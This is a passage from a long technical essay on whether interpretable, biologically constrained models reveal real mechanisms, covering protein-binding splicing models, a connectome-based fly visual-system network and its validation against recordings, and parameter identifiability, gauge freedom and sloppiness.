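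ARGMINN can learn the right motifs and still mark the wrong sites in the genome. On the artificial datasets, at least 90% of the sites it marked were places where Tseng and colleagues had planted a motif. On four real datasets, only 19% to 33% of its sites overlapped with places where an independent experiment had found a protein on the DNA, and it found less than 4% of those places. It may have missed so many partly because the experiment also detected proteins that ARGMINN had no reason to learn. The low overlap is harder to explain, because a conventional search for the same motifs, without the rest of the network, was more precise on all four datasets.

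Tseng and colleagues also show that a network can be accurate while relying on the wrong features. They trained an ordinary network to recognise DNA with the motif of a protein called SPI1, and it was right 88% of the time. They then made sequences that strongly activated its filters but lacked the motif, and its accuracy fell to 55%.

An interpretable design can also fail in the opposite way, by excluding the rule that the cell uses. ExplaiNN, an earlier network of this type, gives each motif a score and adds up the scores. Suppose that a protein binds where motifs A and B occur together, or C and D, but not where any other pair does. If the motifs' scores are a, b, c and d, then a + b and c + d must each reach some threshold t, so the four scores must total at least 2t. But a + c and b + d must each fall below t, so the same total must also be less than 2t, which is impossible. ARGMINN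 can represent such a rule because its later layers process combinations of motifs.

### Recent models built around binding proteins

KATMAP, one of the latest models, comes from the laboratory of Christopher Burge, who helped develop SAM, and learns from data on both splicing and binding. It considers only one splicing protein at a time, as MIT's *A new way to understand and predict gene splicing* explains. This makes its parameters easier to interpret and test experimentally, but it leaves out cooperation between proteins.

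Parnet learns protein binding from data collected in cells, which avoids SAM's main weakness, the difference between binding in a test tube and in a cell. As *The periphery of nuclear speckles defines a spatially and temporally regulated compartment* describes, it builds on a network trained on eCLIP-type data for about 200 proteins, and researchers have used it to predict which introns stay in the RNA. But predictions like these can use Parnet's general internal representation of the RNA, which has no separate channel for each protein. If they do, their accuracy would not show that the model had relied on the binding of particular proteins.

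*SeqMaestro* also shows that a much simpler model can perform well. For the exons that PTBP1 regulates, an additive model with 305 parameters had an AUC of 0.875, and a convolutional network with 613,249 parameters had 0.862. Models that only counted motifs over the whole region reached about 0.72. The additive model did better because it treated the introns before and after the exon separately, and PTBP1's effect depends on which side it binds. A biologist can also read and test all of the additive model's rules.

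Models with protein channels also need to account for differences between cells. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* reports an attempt to use protein binding sites to predict which exons brain cells include. For most proteins, the binding sites near exons that cells usually include differ from those near exons that they usually skip. Among exons whose inclusion varies in neurons, that difference mostly disappeared, and simple models based on binding sites performed poorly. SAM would have a similar difficulty, because it gives the same RNA the same marks in every type of cell, while cells make different amounts of each protein. Because SAM has a channel for each protein, researchers could scale each protein's marks by the amount of that protein in the cell, and then check whether the predictions changed from one cell type to another as splicing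 does.

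## A network wired like the fly's visual system

Gupta and colleagues could check only 18 of their 79 protein channels against binding measured in cells. Neuroscientists have recorded from a much larger share of the neurons in the fruit fly's visual system, including about half of the cell types in Lappalainen and colleagues' model. Each recording is an intermediate measurement. The model learned only from video, so any match between a simulated neuron and a real one is a prediction. This makes the model one of the fairest tests so far of whether a network with an organism's wiring comes to work like the organism.

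### A wiring diagram and its gaps

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* describes how a team mapped the visual system of a male fly. They cut the animal's central nervous system into 66 slabs, each a fiftieth of a millimetre thick, and spent about a year imaging them with seven electron microscopes. Software then found the synapses and pieced together the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes.

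Lappalainen and colleagues started before such complete maps were available. They combined two partial reconstructions, with 1,801 neurons in total, and took the first processing stage from older anatomical studies. The fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 lenses, and the column of cells behind each lens is much like its neighbours, so the team could estimate the connections of a typical column and repeat them across 721 columns.

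The team corrected one important part of the map by hand. T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and a cell needs lopsided inputs to tell one direction from another. Anatomists had reported this asymmetry in the connections from Tm9 cells to T5 cells, but the reconstruction had not fully captured it, so the team replaced those connections with a pattern based on the published anatomy. The test is still valid because the correction did not use any recordings of activity, but the model's wiring is a careful estimate of the fly's that involves some human judgement.

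A connectome also omits information that a simulation needs. According to *Connectomes*, a review of the field, modellers have to use a cell's likely chemical transmitter to infer whether its connections excite or inhibit other cells, and they have to assume how a connection's strength depends on its number of synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues had gene-expression data on the transmitters of most cell types and guessed the rest. They assumed that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, which is unlikely to be exactly true, according to the review.

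### The voltage equation

Each simulated neuron has a single voltage V, which changes according to

τ dV/dt = −V + R + Σⱼ wⱼ f(Vⱼ) + e

R is the neuron's voltage when it receives no input, and e is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. The sum covers all the neurons that connect to this one. The function f sets negative voltages to zero, so a neuron sends no signal until its voltage rises above zero. The weight wⱼ is the product s · n · α from the first section, where s is the sign of the connection, n is its number of synapses and α is the strength of one synapse.

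The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron reacts. For example, a neuron with R = 0.5 and τ = 50 milliseconds might receive its only input through 10 excitatory synapses, each of strength 0.02, from a cell whose voltage jumps from 0 to 2. The input is then 10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.4, so the neuron's voltage climbs from 0.5 towards 0.9, covering about 63% of that distance in the first 50 milliseconds. A neuron with a longer time constant would respond later. Detecting motion depends on such delays, because the circuit has to compare the light reaching one lens now with the light that reached its neighbour a moment ago.

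The connectome and the gene-expression data supply 604 signs, one for each pair of connected cell types, and 2,355 synapse counts, which also depend on how far apart the two cells are. Training sets 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths, which makes 734 numbers. (The model has 64 cell types, but one large cell, CT1, counts twice because its two ends work almost independently.)

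Lappalainen and colleagues also calculate how much each assumption reduces the model's set of adjustable numbers. A network of this size would have about 2.2 billion of them if any neuron could connect to any other. Making all columns alike reduces this to about 3 million, and limiting connections to nearby columns reduces it to about 385,000. Specifying which cell types connect leaves about 55,000, and using the synapse counts leaves 734. The largest reduction, by a factor of about 700, comes from treating all columns alike, which an ordinary convolutional network also does.

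### Training on a film

The team trained the network to estimate *optic flow*, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known. A second, smaller network, the *decoder*, converts the activity of 34 of the cell types into an estimate of the flow. The decoder receives only their current activity, so the simulated neurons have to compare past and present images. Training adjusts the fly circuit and the decoder together.

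Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring. Chance differences in training, such as the order of the film clips and random changes to their brightness, gave the models different settings.

None of them is very good at the task. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared ten of the best with ordinary convolutional networks on the same film. A model that always reported no motion would have an error of 1,209.6 on Dhawan's scale. The fly models averaged 1,132.7, about 6% lower. A convolutional network with the same number of adjustable values as a fly model and its decoder averaged 1,098.7, and one with nearly a million averaged 1,028.8. The fly models had probably trained on some of the test clips, which may have given them an unfair advantage.

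If accuracy on the task were the evidence for mechanism, the convolutional networks would therefore have the better claim. According to the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' reports on the paper, a referee asked how well the models detect motion. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that this mattered little, because the task's purpose was to constrain the parameters enough to predict neural activity. Their reply seems right, and it means that the case for the model depends on recordings of neural activity rather than on accurate output.

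### Matches with recorded neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Many neurons in the fly's visual system raise their voltage mainly when the image gets brighter (ON cells) or mainly when it gets darker (OFF cells). To classify a simulated cell, the team showed the model a bright flash and a dark flash and calculated

(response to bright − response to dark) / (response to bright + response to dark)

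A positive value indicates an ON cell and a negative value an OFF cell. The median across the ensemble was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the single model with the lowest task error was correct for 30.

The second set of predictions concerned motion. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. Each type has four subtypes, a to d, one for each of the four main directions. The ensemble correctly predicted that both types detect motion and that the main cells that give them input do not. Lopsided wiring alone does not explain this result, because 19 cell types have lopsided inputs from several columns, but the models predicted that only 12 detect direction, and the degree of lopsidedness did not predict which.

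Some of the models' predictions were wrong. When the team flashed light at a single lens, the voltage of Tm4 cells rose in the best-performing group of models, whereas it falls in the fly. In many models, T5 cells also responded to moving bright edges, which real T5 cells do not. One referee suggested that training may shape T5 less precisely than T4 because the decoder relies mostly on T4 cells. The referee was still asking for an explanation in the final round of review.

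Whether the models match the fly also depends on which recordings they are compared with. A T4 cell could distinguish directions by amplifying its response to motion in its preferred direction, suppressing its response to motion in the opposite direction, or both. In the models, T4 cells only suppress. This agrees with direct voltage recordings, but some studies that measured calcium in the cells also found amplification. Lappalainen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the methods and prefer the voltage recordings, which is reasonable for a model of voltages. Until experimenters settle the matter, though, this agreement is weaker evidence than the clear results on light and dark.

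### What each kind of wiring data contributes

The paper's most useful experiments are its ablations, in which the team removed one kind of measurement at a time, let training set the missing values, and checked which predictions still held. In one version, they kept all the measurements but left the circuit's own settings random and trained only the decoder.

| Version of the model | ON or OFF preference | Whether a cell detects direction | Which direction it prefers |
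|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained | Good | Good | Good |
| Full wiring, circuit untrained | Good | Poor | Poor |
| No synapse counts | Good | Good | Poor |
| No signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Neither counts nor signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Signs, but wiring known only by cell type | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Wiring known only by cell type, no signs | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Training therefore contributes almost nothing to the perfect score on ON and OFF cells, which comes mainly from the signs of the connections. Photoreceptors raise their voltage in light and inhibit L1 cells, so L1's voltage falls in light. L1 in turn inhibits Mi1 cells, so Mi1's voltage rises in light, making it an ON cell. Many cells can be classified correctly by counting the inhibitory steps between the eye and the cell. The wiring and gene-expression data predict these responses well, but the score is little evidence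 of whether training found the fly's solution.

Detecting direction requires both training and wiring at the level of individual cells. A model built only from connections between cell types specifies that Mi4 cells contact T4 cells, but not that they do so from one side, and without that detail it did not predict the right motion detectors. Predicting the preferred direction correctly also requires synapse counts and signs. This is the most demanding of the three predictions and the best evidence for the model, though it rests on only eight subtypes.

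Accuracy on the training task would not have revealed any of this. The version with the least wiring information, whose circuit had 11,593 adjustable parameters compared with the full model's 734, was slightly better at estimating optic flow but much worse at predicting what the neurons do.

The training task also matters. At a referee's request, Lappalainen and colleagues trained a version of the network to reproduce its input instead of estimating motion, and it predicted neural activity no better than the untrained circuit did. Another referee had objected to the abstract's claim that connectivity measurements alone could predict neural activity, since the team also had to know what the circuit computes. The team changed the sentence to refer to "a specified neural computation". To use this method on a circuit whose purpose is unknown, researchers would first have to guess the purpose.

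They also tested how much the predictions depend on sorting neurons into the right types. Treating the four T4 subtypes as one type, and likewise the four T5 subtypes, did not make the predictions worse. Reducing all the cell types to three (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made them about as poor as those of the untrained circuit.

One referee asked for a control network with the same sparseness and overall statistics as the fly's but different connections. The team answered with the ablations. These loosen the wiring, so training can still find the right connections, whereas the control would force the network to use wrong ones. The ablations show that a model lacking part of the wiring usually gets the preferred directions wrong, so not every trained network would match them. They don't show how often a complete but false wiring diagram would do as well as the real one.

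### Three versions of T4c

In the fly, T4c cells respond to bright edges moving upwards. The 50 models had the same wiring and similar task errors, but their predictions for T4c differed. Lappalainen and colleagues clustered the models by how T4c responded to film clips and found three groups.

| T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
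| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The task error is the average distance between the estimated and true motion on film clips left out of training. Reversing the cell's preference raises this error by 0.019, or 0.36%, while losing the preference raises it by 1.1%.

The difference between the first two groups comes from two of the cell types that send input to T4c. In the correct models, Mi1 and Tm3 cells excite T4c quickly from the centre of its field of view, and Mi4 cells inhibit it from above after a delay. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an edge takes 50 milliseconds to cross from one column to the next, and the inhibition arrives 50 milliseconds after the edge reaches the upper column. An edge moving upwards reaches the centre at time 0 and excites T4c at once. It reaches the upper column at 50 milliseconds, so the inhibition arrives at 100 milliseconds, after T4c has responded.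 An edge moving downwards crosses the upper column first, at −50 milliseconds, so the inhibition arrives at time 0, together with the excitation, and cancels it.

Mi9 cells also inhibit T4c, from the opposite side. In the fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell, so a bright edge triggers inhibition only from above. In the second group of models, Mi9 responds to light and Mi4 to darkness, so the inhibition comes from below and T4c responds to downward motion instead. The signs of the connections are the same in both groups, but a cell that receives both excitation and inhibition can become an ON cell or an OFF cell depending on which is stronger, and training sets the strengths.

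The reversal adds so little error partly because each model has its own decoder. If a model's T4c cells respond to downward motion, its decoder can learn to treat their activity as a sign of downward motion, and the final estimate is nearly unaffected. Training on the film clips can penalize a model that lacks a detector for some direction, but it does little to determine which cell type detects which direction.

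The correct group did have the lowest error. Across all 50 models, lower task error also correlated (0.60) with more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and the cells that provide their input. Lappalainen and colleagues suggest using task error to rank models when no recordings exist. But task error accounts for only 36% of the variation in realism, so the ranking would help but often be wrong. Dhawan, Karaneen and colleagues (2026) also retrained ensembles of the same model and found that similar task performance does not reliably identify the solutions whose tuning matches experiment.

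An experimenter could settle the question with one recording from a T4c cell while showing the fly bright edges moving up and down. A stronger response to upward motion would rule out the second and third groups. The experimenter could then also predict that Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 an OFF cell, because these properties occur together in the models. They could equally well record from Mi4 or Mi9 and predict T4c's preferred direction. Experiments on flies have confirmed all three properties.

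One referee said that needing recordings to pick the right models was a potentially serious limitation, since recordings may be hard to obtain in less studied circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that there would be no hypotheses at all without the connectome and the model, and only a few with them. That is a convincing defence of the model's usefulness, but the referee's objection still holds against the claim that wiring and good performance are enough to reveal the mechanism. More than 60 years of research on the fly's visual system made it easy to see which group of models was right. In a new circuit, the second group would have looked almost as good as the first.

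### New predictions and later tests

The models also make predictions about cells that nobody had tested. Many of the best models predict that one of these, TmY3, detects moving bright edges by itself. TmY3 receives no input from T4, T5 or any other known motion detector, so this would make it part of a separate motion pathway.

Lappalainen and colleagues report in their supplement that the 50 models fall into four groups in their predictions for TmY3. In one group TmY3 prefers edges moving downwards or from front to back, in another it prefers edges moving from back to front, and in the other two it has no preferred direction. Only the first group has the right ON or OFF preference for every cell that provides input to TmY3; the other three get Mi9 wrong. The team therefore favours the first group. This is a good way to use known recordings to narrow down an uncertain prediction, but it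 assumes that a model with the right inputs to TmY3 also combines them correctly.

Two referees wanted an experiment on TmY3. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that they run computational laboratories and could not do one, but that unpublished work in Michael Reiser's laboratory hinted at motion selectivity, though the overall picture was more complicated. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether TmY3's preferred direction is the one that the favoured group predicts.

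For TmY4, which does receive input from T4, the models also often predict a response to moving bright edges. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* uses a more complete connectome and infers function directly from the connections, without training a network. It finds that TmY4 receives inhibition from cells that respond to horizontal motion across the whole field of view, and suggests that such background motion may suppress TmY4. The two predictions are compatible, since a cell could respond to a small moving object but not when the whole scene moves. But Lappalainen and colleagues left out most wide-branching cells like these, so their model could not have predicted the suppression.

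Dhawan tested the released models on two visual illusions that real flies respond to. In *reverse-phi*, a pattern moves in small steps while its bright and dark parts swap at each step, and flies see it moving backwards. Most of the fly models also reversed the direction under some conditions, 46 of 50 in the best case, but only a few did at other speeds and stripe widths. The convolutional networks trained on the same film also reversed it under some conditions, although they have none of the fly's wiring. Reproducing this illusion is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the fly's mechanism.

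The other illusion is a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light. Flies turn when they see it, and the effect largely disappears when experimenters silence T4 and T5. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would signal motion in the fly's turning direction, and that the direction would flip when the gradients were reversed. Only three models passed for each version of the pattern, and none passed for both. The models' typical response to the still pattern was less than 3% of their response to a moving one.

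Dhawan suggests that training on true optic flow may have removed the effect, since a network loses accuracy if it outputs motion for a still image. No experiment has tested this explanation, but it is plausible and would apply to other models trained this way. The fly's circuit evolved to guide behaviour, and it makes mistakes that a network trained to be correct learns to avoid. The test is also indirect. It compares the decoder's output with a fly's turning, so the error could be in the decoder.

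### Another explanation of the timing

Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond to a sudden light with a brief burst of activity, and others keep responding as long as the light is on. Lappalainen and colleagues' model can produce these differences by learning a different time constant for each cell type. Borst (2025), in *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe*, offers another explanation of the same responses, also based on the connectome.

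Borst gave all 65 simulated cell types the same basic time constant, 40 milliseconds. Each type had only two adjustable numbers, one that scaled all its inputs and one that scaled all its outputs. Unlike Lappalainen and colleagues, Borst fitted these numbers directly to recordings from 13 cell types. The model already fit well, with an error of about 7% of the strength of the data. Most of the cells that should respond briefly did so, but some responses oscillated, and the cell type L5 responded for too long.

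Borst then added a current to the five types of L cell, which receive signals from the photoreceptors. This *H-current* switches on when a cell's voltage falls and pushes the voltage back up, which shortens the response to light. With this current, most simulated responses were almost indistinguishable from the recorded ones. When Borst switched it off, all the cells responded for as long as the light lasted. Borst concludes that the brief responses begin in these L cells and that later cells mostly inherit them.

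Switching off the current shows only what that fitted model depends on. The fly may not need the current, because the version fitted without it also produced mostly brief responses in the right cells, through feedback between neurons. Gene-expression data support Borst's explanation better, because L1, L2 and L5 strongly express the gene for the channel that carries the H-current. Borst proposes blocking that gene in flies and recording from the cells further along, many of which should lose their brief responses if the explanation is right.

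The learned time constants are therefore among the least certain parts of Lappalainen and colleagues' model, which has no H-current. If the real cells use one, the model can still predict when a neuron responds, but its time constants would summarize the effects of a current it leaves out.

### Sparse and dense wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their model worked as well as it did because the fly's neurons connect to relatively few others. Fewer connections mean fewer connection strengths to learn and perhaps fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks, where they could know the right answer.

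They first trained networks with six hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and removed different proportions of the connections. These networks stood in for the real brain. They built a copy of each network with the same connections and signs but random strengths, and trained it on the same digits. They then showed both networks 10,000 images and compared the responses of corresponding neurons.

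When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, the typical correlation between a neuron and its copy was 0.85. At 80% it was 0.38, even though the wiring was exactly right and both networks had learned the task. In a second version, the copies started with rough estimates of the true connection strengths, off by up to 50%, and training penalised them for moving far from these estimates. The correlation was then above 0.9 at every level of connectivity. The team places the fly model between the two versions, because synapse counts give a connection's strength relative to others between the same two cell types, but not its absolute strength.

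One referee objected to both results. The referee found the second unsurprising, since the copies were trained to stay near the right answer, and argued that the first might not show any difference in mechanism. In a dense network, many neurons have nearly the same connections, so two of them can swap roles between the original and the copy. The copy then works in the same way as the original, but those two neurons match their namesakes poorly. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that experimenters can identify real neurons by their shape and genes as well as their connections. They also dropped the comparison for fully connected networks, where neurons cannot be distinguished by their connections.

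The objection weakens the claim that dense networks find different mechanisms, but anyone using one to learn what a particular neuron does would be misled either way. The figure of 0.85 for sparse networks is probably optimistic, because the copies had exactly the same kind of neurons and the same task as the originals, while the fly model simplifies its neurons and only approximates what the circuit is for. The method of removing connections may also have raised the figure. It kept the strongest connections of a trained network, so the remaining wiring already contained information about how the original solved the task. Evolution may have shaped the fly's wiring in a similar way, but a simulation cannot show that it did.

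### The connectome against rewired copies

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, ran something closer to the randomised-structure control the referee had asked for. Dhiman used the same simulated neurons and number of connections, but gave the network the simpler task of reporting the direction of a moving edge.

The fly's wiring gave no advantage when Dhiman started a network with the real connectome and one with random connections from the same untrained settings. The random network's error was lower by 0.002. The real connectome had appeared to have a large advantage in the first comparison, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, against 0.698 for random connections. But both networks in that comparison had started from the settings of a network already trained with the real connectome, which suited the real wiring and not the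 random one.

The real network still had slightly lower average activity, so Dhiman made the control stricter. The first random wiring had not preserved how many connections each neuron sends and receives. The stricter method swaps the targets of two connections at a time, so if neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, A is rewired to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections. Pathway researchers could similarly preserve the number of pathways each gene belongs to. With this control, the difference in activity disappeared as well. Over five rewired networks with three training runs each, the average error was 0.5155 for the real wiring and 0.5172 for the rewired copies, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

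Dhiman's study is a good warning about starting points and weak controls, but it provides little evidence about whether the fly model has the right mechanism. Dhiman compared the networks after only 5 and 10 training steps, while Lappalainen and colleagues trained theirs for about 250,000. The errors suggest that Dhiman's networks had hardly begun to learn. The target is two numbers that give the direction of motion, and if the error is averaged over the two, as it usually is, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5. All the networks that started from untrained settings had errors close to 0.5.

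The rewired copies also resemble the original. Dhiman made 250,000 exchanges in each copy, and each exchange alters two connections, so at most 500,000 of the 1,513,231 connections changed. Because at least two thirds of the fly's wiring was still in place, a tie between the original and a rewired copy is less surprising than a tie with a fully scrambled one.

Finally, Dhiman measured how fast the networks learned and how active they were, but did not compare any simulated neuron with a recording. Lappalainen and colleagues' main claim is about neurons, and a rewired network could learn the task just as fast and still predict their activity badly. To test this, researchers would need to rewire most of the connections, train the copies as long as the originals, and check whether their T4 and T5 cells still respond most strongly to the correct directions of motion.

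## When the right wiring allows several mechanisms

The 50 fly models had the same wiring and almost the same accuracy, but their predictions differed on which direction of motion T4c cells respond to. A better wiring diagram would not have shown which prediction was right, because the models differed only in values that training had set.

Whether training finds the right parameter values depends on how tightly the data constrain them. A parameter is *structurally identifiable* if unlimited, noise-free data of the kind being modelled would leave only one possible value for it. It is *practically identifiable* if the available data narrow it to a usefully small range.

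A single unit is enough to show a structural failure. Suppose a unit multiplies a positive signal x by a gain g and passes the result on through an outgoing weight v, so that the network's output is

y = v · g · x

The output is 6x whether g = 2 and v = 3 or g = 6 and v = 1, so any amount of data on x and y would show only that v times g is 6. But the unit's activity when x is 1 would be 2 in the first case and 6 in the second. If the unit stands for a neuron, an experimenter could tell the two cases apart by recording from it, provided the recording has a known scale.

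Practical failures are less obvious. Imagine two proteins that decay at different rates, a and b, in a cell where researchers can measure only the total:

total = e^(−at) + e^(−bt)

With perfect data, we could work out both rates, though not which protein has which. But rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per hour give a total of 0.669 after one hour, and two equal rates of 1.1 give 0.666. Both curves start at 2 and never differ by more than 0.005, so they would be hard to tell apart with an instrument whose error is even 1% of the starting amount.

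### A constant that can move between positions

Models of how strongly a protein binds to DNA or RNA usually have a structural ambiguity that no experiment can remove. The simplest models add up a contribution from the letter at each position, as SAM's fixed motifs do. Suppose that at position 1 an A contributes 1 and a C contributes 3, and at position 2 an A contributes 4 and a C contributes 2. Adding 10 to both numbers at position 1 and subtracting 10 from both at position 2 leaves each sequence's total unchanged.

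| Sequence | Original score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 + 4 = 5 | 11 − 6 = 5 |
| AC | 1 + 2 = 3 | 11 − 8 = 3 |
| CA | 3 + 4 = 7 | 13 − 6 = 7 |
| CC | 3 + 2 = 5 | 13 − 8 = 5 |

Every prediction is the same, but someone reading the new numbers might conclude that position 1 does all the binding and position 2 opposes it. Physicists call this kind of change a *gauge freedom*. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, write that differences between such settings have "no biological meaning even in principle". The gain and the outgoing weight are different, because each setting of them implies something different about a neuron that someone could record.

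The remedy is to agree on a convention, which is called *fixing the gauge*. *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026) gives a minimal example, a sequence of one letter that can be A or B. The model scores each letter by adding its contribution to a constant. With a constant of 0 and contributions of 0 for A and 2 for B, A scores 0 and B scores 2. A constant of 1 and contributions of −1 and 1 give the same scores. This second set of numbers follows the *zero-sum* convention, in which the contributions at each position add up to zero and the constant is the average score. Under the *wild-type* convention, the constant is the score of the natural sequence, and the contributions describe the effects of mutating it.

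The choice can greatly alter how a model reads. Posfai and colleagues fitted a model to measurements of nearly 160,000 variants of GB1, a piece of a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. The variants differed at four positions, each of which could hold any of 20 amino acids. The model has 1 constant, 80 contributions from single amino acids and 2,400 from pairs. For L positions and α possible letters, the number of gauge freedoms in such a model is

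L + [L(L − 1)/2] × (2α − 1) = 4 + 6 × 39 = 238

The data could determine at most 2,243 of the 2,481 numbers independently. The constant is −4.68 under the zero-sum convention and −0.21 under the wild-type convention. Under the zero-sum convention, pairs of amino acids account for 2.15 of the 4.47 points by which the natural protein outscores the average variant. Under the wild-type convention, all contributions to the natural protein's score from single amino acids and pairs are zero. Whether almost half of the advantage comes from interactions therefore depends on the convention used.

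In models without pairs, the difference between two letters at the same position does not depend on the convention. Researchers comparing a channel's learned motif with a laboratory motif should therefore use these differences, or first convert both motifs to the same convention.

### One rhythm from 452,516 circuits

Parameters with a clear physical meaning can also vary widely without changing what a circuit does. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, modelled a small group of neurons in the lobster's stomach that produces a repeating three-part rhythm. Their model has three neurons (a pacemaker and two followers, called LP and PY) and seven synapses. They tried five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to almost full control of the receiving cell, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

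About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, all 15 features were within the lobsters' normal range. These circuits included every combination of the model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero, so some of the successful circuits lacked a synapse that real lobsters have.

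The exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was stronger than the third-lowest setting in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. It is weak in real lobsters too. The rhythm does constrain this synapse, but Prinz and colleagues could tell only because they had searched so many combinations. A single well-fitted model would have given a definite value to all seven synapses, with no sign that six of them were nearly arbitrary.

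A stricter match did little to narrow the range of synapse strengths. Prinz and colleagues picked three successful circuits and, for each, found between 207 and 633 others that were within 10% of it on all 15 features. Most synapse strengths in these groups still covered the full range. *ApproxBrain* (2026) describes a case where strictness mattered more, a search for the smallest group of neurons that can reproduce the behaviour of a connectome-constrained model. With an error tolerance of 0.05, the search found only one group of the minimum size, but with a tolerance of 0.10 it found at least three groups of 148 or 149 neurons. A claim that a circuit has a unique solution therefore needs to include the tolerance.

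The lobster model is simplified, and a real circuit also has to work when hormones and other chemicals alter its cells, which might rule out many of the 452,516 combinations. But experimenters had already found that in real animals, the strength of a given current in the same identified neuron can differ severalfold between preparations. Prinz and colleagues suggest that animals regulate the rhythm itself more tightly than the strengths of the currents that produce it. If so, some parameters have no single correct value, and modellers should look for features shared by all the working settings. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a follow-up study, takes this approach by testing 100 different settings that produce similar output, instead of just one.

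### Tight predictions from loose parameters

The two decaying proteins show how a model can predict well when its parameters are uncertain. Raising both rates by 0.1 lowers the total after one hour from 0.669 to 0.605. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1, so that both equal 1.1, lowers it only to 0.666. Data on the total therefore determine the average of the two rates much more precisely than the difference between them, but predicting the total mainly requires the average.

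In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, metabolism and daily rhythms. Every model had some combinations of parameters that were *stiff*, meaning a small change to them altered the model's behaviour, and others that were *sloppy*, meaning even a large change had little effect. In all but one of the models, the sloppiest combination could change more than 1,000 times as much as the stiffest for the same effect on behaviour.

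Much better data would not have solved the problem. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how uncertain the parameters would be if researchers had an exactly correct model and 100 data points for every parameter, each with an error of 10%. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

One of the 17 models describes how cells respond to growth factors. Its makers fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points, and the plausible range for every parameter still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet the model made precise predictions of what would happen if experimenters blocked part of the pathway, and experiments confirmed some of them. To predict one of these responses as precisely by measuring the parameters directly, researchers would have to measure all 24 relevant ones to within 25%. If they measured 23 that well but knew the last only to within a factor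 of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless.

This complicates the argument from prediction, because a model correctly predicted the effects of an intervention even though none of its parameters was well determined. The success supports the model's account of which molecules affect which, but not its rate for any one reaction. Even the support for the wiring is limited, because, as Gutenkunst and colleagues point out, one suitably adjusted pathway in a model may reproduce the combined effect of two parallel pathways in the cell.

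They advise modellers to concentrate on predictions rather than parameters. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how a cell will respond to a drug, but it means giving up on finding out what each part does. One alternative is to design experiments that measure the sloppy combinations of parameters. But White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, show that the results of such experiments can depend on details the modellers left out, so that the model no longer fits. That failure is useful to a modeller who wants to know whether the mechanism is right.

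Neural networks have sloppy parameter combinations too. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks trained to imitate another network of fixed size. Each neuron added to an imitator brought 21 parameters. While the imitator was smaller than the original, each added neuron also brought about 10.8 new directions in which changing the parameters affected the imitator's behaviour. Once the imitator was as large as the original, each added neuron brought only 1.7 such directions.

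### Students with the teacher's wiring

A connectome removes many of these free parameters, but it does not include properties of individual cells, such as how strongly each one responds to its input. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied what this leaves undetermined by simulating pairs of networks. One network, the *teacher*, stands for a brain. The other, the *student*, has the teacher's connectome but has to learn the properties of its cells. Because the teacher is also simulated, the researchers can compare every neuron in the student with its counterpart in the teacher.

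Knowing a network's wiring and task is often not enough to predict its activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar report that a student network with the teacher network's connectome can perform the teacher's task with quite different activity. But when they trained students to match recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons, the students also predicted the unrecorded neurons far better than chance. The number of recordings needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it combines, and not on the number of neurons. Students without the connectome could not predict the unrecorded neurons.

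An invented network of 100 neurons shows why. Suppose that every neuron responds to one shared signal S, so that the activity of neuron i is

rᵢ = mᵢS

where the connectome gives mᵢ. The shared signal is an outside input of 1 plus feedback from all the neurons:

S = 1 + n₁g₁r₁ + n₂g₂r₂ + … + n₁₀₀g₁₀₀r₁₀₀

The connectome also gives the n's, but the gains g are unknown. Replacing each r with mS gives

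S = 1 + KS, or S = 1/(1 − K), where K = n₁m₁g₁ + n₂m₂g₂ + … + n₁₀₀m₁₀₀g₁₀₀

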